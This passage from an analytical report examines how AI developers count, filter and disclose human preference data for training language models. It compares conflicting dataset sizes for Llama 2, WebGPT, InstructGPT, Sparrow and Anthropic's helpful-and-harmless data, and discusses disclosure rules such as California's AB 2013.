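The same number of judgments could also cost one developer several times as much as another, because typical wages differ widely between Southeast Asia and the United States. Chalkidis notes that 53% of InstructGPT's labelers lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, while Anthropic hired only people in the United States for its helpful-and-harmless data.

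### Data that people produced and developers discarded

Developers buy some judgments that never reach a training set, such as the near-ties that Meta dropped for Llama 3.1 and the weaker work in vendors' early batches. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000. His estimate for Llama 2 implies a price of $5.64 per comparison, so that contract would buy about 89,000 comparisons. He thinks developers have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on human data that their final models never used.

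The effect of rejected batches on a published total depends on the delivery schedule. If a vendor delivers six equal batches and the developer rejects the first two, the total falls by a third. Llama 2's first two batches contained only 1.6% of its comparisons because Meta kept increasing the weekly volume, so rejecting both would have barely changed the total.

Filtering can also happen in several stages, each with its own total. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses votes from Code Arena, where people ask two unnamed models to build a website and choose the one they prefer. The researchers removed ties, websites that failed to build, pairs with almost identical output, and votes from people who had spent less than a minute or more than ten minutes trying the websites. They released only 6,390 of the remaining 6,858 comparisons because of "internal filtering policies". A count of the public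 file therefore leaves out 468 comparisons that the researchers used, as well as every vote they had already removed.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and screening

Only some totals include the judgments people made to test a model. OpenAI collected many of WebGPT's comparisons for evaluation, such as choosing training settings, and then reused them to train reward models. It trained on about 16,000 of the 21,548 comparisons and used the other 5,500 or so only for evaluation. InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts are all training data, so comparing the two totals directly would overstate WebGPT's training data by about a third.

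Llama 2's total excludes the ratings from its main evaluations. The safety tests used 1,351 single-turn prompts and 623 longer conversations, and three people rated each response, which makes 5,922 ratings per model. Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with at least four other chat models, so these tests took at least 29,000 ratings.

Over 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, also took part in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model give harmful answers. They labeled each conversation by type and degree of risk, and Meta used some of the results in later training. It is unclear how much of this work, if any, is counted in the 27,540 demonstrations or the 1.4 million comparisons.

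A count of successful attacks would be a poor measure of red-teaming effort, because attacks became harder as the model improved. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, red teamers went from finding 1.8 violating prompts per person per hour to finding 0.45, so finding 100 would have taken about 56 person-hours at first and about 222 later.

Developers also pay people to show that they can do the job. OpenAI gave WebGPT's applicants a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers then completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler do the same ones. If all 56 contractors took part, they made about 5,600 judgments on only about 100 pairs of answers. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which is useful for judging data quality, but the repeated judgments add almost no new training examples.

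### Labels from earlier models and model judges

A total can also include judgments that people made for another model. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, lists 73,273 comparisons for training the reward models that predict people's preferences. DeepMind had collected 23,412 of these for GopherCite, an earlier model that supported its answers with evidence, so 49,861 were new.

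Most of the new judgments were choices between four responses. The team paired the chosen response with each of the others, which turned one choice into three training pairs. By this method, all 73,273 choices would produce 144,852 pairs. The size of Sparrow's preference data therefore depends on whether a reader counts new choices, all choices or training pairs.

Human labels can also reach a model indirectly, through another model that learned from them, as may have happened when GPT-4o judged Tülu 3's responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) describes a case where these labels can be counted. In one version, the researchers trained a small model on the human labels for 20% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, or about 34,000 comparisons. The small model then chose the better response in each of the remaining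 136,000 or so, and the researchers trained a larger model on its choices.

People did not directly label the larger model's preference data, but 34,000 human labels influenced every choice in it. A report could accurately describe the project as using no human preferences in the final stage, 34,000 human preferences, or a 170,000-pair dataset. The third description would mislead anyone who assumed that people had labeled every pair.

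The researchers also gave each pair a weight based on the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × (σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − 0.5)

Here r is the small model's score for a response, and σ is the function reward models use to turn a gap in scores into a probability. A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0, a one-point gap gives 0.46, and a two-point gap gives 0.76. Some of the 136,000 pairs therefore contribute almost nothing to training, though each is counted in the total.

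With these weights, the larger model did better than one trained on human labels. The evidence that the small model is a good substitute for people is limited, because Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured success with another reward model's scores. The experiments do show that a few human labels can influence a much larger dataset.

### Four public datasets with conflicting counts

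Reports that reuse public data often disagree about how much of it there is. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on four datasets of human preferences whose sizes vary widely between papers:

| Dataset | Comparisons in Meta's count | Lowest count elsewhere | Highest count elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 385,563 | 385,800 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 16,900 | 21,548 |
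| OpenAI summaries | 176,625 | 64,832 | 193,841 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 166,353 | 86,000 | 169,550 |

Adding up the lowest figure in each row gives about 239,000 comparisons, and adding up the highest gives about 771,000. The difference has several causes, some of which we can trace.

#### Stanford Human Preferences

The preferences in this dataset come from votes on Reddit comments, not from hired annotators. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the dataset's size as 385,563 but describes that figure as a count of questions and comments.

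The figure is the number of comment pairs, and one question can produce several. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) gets 18,013 pairs from 3,786 questions on one Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, an average of 4.8 pairs per question.

The slightly larger total comes from rounding. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) splits the data into 349,000 training examples, 18,400 validation examples and 18,400 test examples, which add up to 385,800.

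Meta's figure is less than a fifth of the full dataset. *VPO* (2024) follows a convention of keeping at most five pairs per post, so that posts with many comments don't dominate the training data. Meta may have applied a similar limit, though this is a guess.

#### WebGPT

OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons but released fewer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists 19,578 for the public dataset, which includes ties.

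Ties could explain much of the gap between 19,578 and Meta's 13,333. Nakano and colleagues trained on ties by treating each answer as having a 50% chance of being preferred. Meta's training method needed a winner and a loser for each pair, so Meta would have had to drop ties or handle them differently. If ties explained the whole gap, they would make up 32% of the public dataset. Researchers often drop ties when they reuse this kind of data. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) does so for WebGPT, the OpenAI summaries and a later version of the Stanford dataset.

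The 16,900 in Chalkidis's survey is harder to explain because it doesn't match the number OpenAI collected, the number it released, or the roughly 16,000 it used for training.

#### OpenAI's summaries

Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons for training. Chalkidis puts the public release at about 179,000, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* puts it at 193,841. The release also contains human ratings of single summaries, so the highest count may include about 15,000 items that are not comparisons.

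#### Anthropic's data

The usual figure of about 160,000 for this dataset covers only the training data. *Pref-CTRL* lists 161,000 training examples and 8,550 test examples. The DPO survey's total of 169,352 appears to cover the same data with less rounding.

The lowest count, 86,000, comes from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which lists 42,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness. The harmlessness figure is close to Meta's 43,966, but Meta's helpfulness figure is 122,387, so the paper probably used only part of the helpfulness data.

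### An audit of six model families

Chalkidis's survey shows how rarely large developers publish a count. He checked the public documents for six model families against ten questions about the goals developers set for their models, who chose those goals, how annotators worked, and how developers filtered and used the data. One question covers how much human preference data the developer collected, but none covers how long the work took or what it paid.

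| Model family | Amount of preference data that Chalkidis found | What later documents describe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | About 51,000 prompts for InstructGPT | "Additional labeled comparison data" for GPT-4 |
| Anthropic's Claude | About 160,000 comparisons for an early assistant | Workers who choose the better response, for Claude 3 and Claude 4 |
| Meta's Llama | About 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 | "Human-generated data from our vendors" for Llama 4 |
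| Google's Gemini | None given | Human raters who compare responses |
| Google's Gemma | None given | Pairs of preferences from human raters |
| Alibaba's Qwen | None given | Annotators who rank responses |

The last column shows that a missing count doesn't mean a developer stopped using human annotators. Anthropic's documents for Claude 4, released in May 2025, three years after the company last published a count, describe workers choosing between responses.

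The survey covers 24 model versions, some of them grouped together. Chalkidis excluded the first Llama and the first Qwen because they didn't use human feedback, which leaves 22. He found a figure for three of them. He didn't include the "over 10M human-annotated examples" on the Llama 3 model card, and including that figure would make it four.

His summary is less reliable than his detailed answers. It puts the early datasets at 50,000 to 200,000 "pairs", but the 51,094 items in InstructGPT's dataset are prompts, which would yield about 307,000 to 1.8 million pairs before dropping ties. It also groups Qwen 2.5 with projects that used millions of pairs, although he says in his detailed answers that no information is available on volume for the Qwen family.

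The survey also leaves out several developers that publish more. Chalkidis didn't examine OLMo or DeepSeek, and he mentions Nvidia's HelpSteer only as a public dataset. His findings therefore apply only to the six families.

### Why some developers publish counts and others don't

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it withheld details of the dataset and training method because of competition and safety concerns. Other explanations for such omissions come mostly from outsiders. Chalkidis suggests secrecy as one reason, and also that developers now write more about reasoning and other new abilities, that their methods for collecting preferences have changed little, and that they rely more on feedback from models.

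The shift from human annotators to models can't fully explain why some reports omit the count, since Anthropic still described human comparisons for Claude 4. A developer that had replaced most of the human work with models could also have reported the smaller number, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-4 340B.

Contracts are another possible obstacle. Lambert writes that data vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data they bought. This could explain why a developer keeps a dataset private, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing its size. Nvidia released judgments from annotators that Scale AI had recruited, so vendors sometimes agree to a release.

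The developers that publish counts are probably not typical. Since 2023, the largest counts have come from Meta and Nvidia, which also release their models' weights. According to Chalkidis's survey, which covers documents up to August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no counts since 2023 for their main commercial models. They may have collected far more or far fewer annotations than Meta.

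Developers may also be more likely to publish a number that makes them look good. Nvidia's "only approximately 20K" made its method look efficient, while Meta's "over 10M" suggested that a great deal of human work went into Llama 3. A company with an ordinary amount of data has less reason to mention it. If so, the published counts overrepresent very small and very large collections, and their average is a poor estimate for a developer that publishes no count.

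### Disclosure rules and indexes

California's AB 2013, a law on training-data transparency, requires developers to disclose the number of data points in their datasets. For preference data, a data point could be a ranking, a comparison or a derived pair, so the number would be hard to interpret unless the developer also gave the unit. The annotation counts discussed so far all come from papers, model cards, blog posts and public datasets, not legal filings.

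Indexes that grade openness don't necessarily require developers to report an annotation count. The European Open Source AI Index rates models on 14 measures, including whether developers document and release the data used for fine-tuning. A developer could do well on that measure by publishing the dataset, and anyone could then count the rows.

Meta's model card for *Llama 3* mentions public instruction datasets and over 10 million human-annotated examples. The European Open Source AI Index's entry on the model, last updated in June 2025, says that the card gives no detail on training data and wrongly states that there is "no information available on instruction-tuning". Its criticism of the documentation is still fair, since Meta neither defined an "example" nor released the data.
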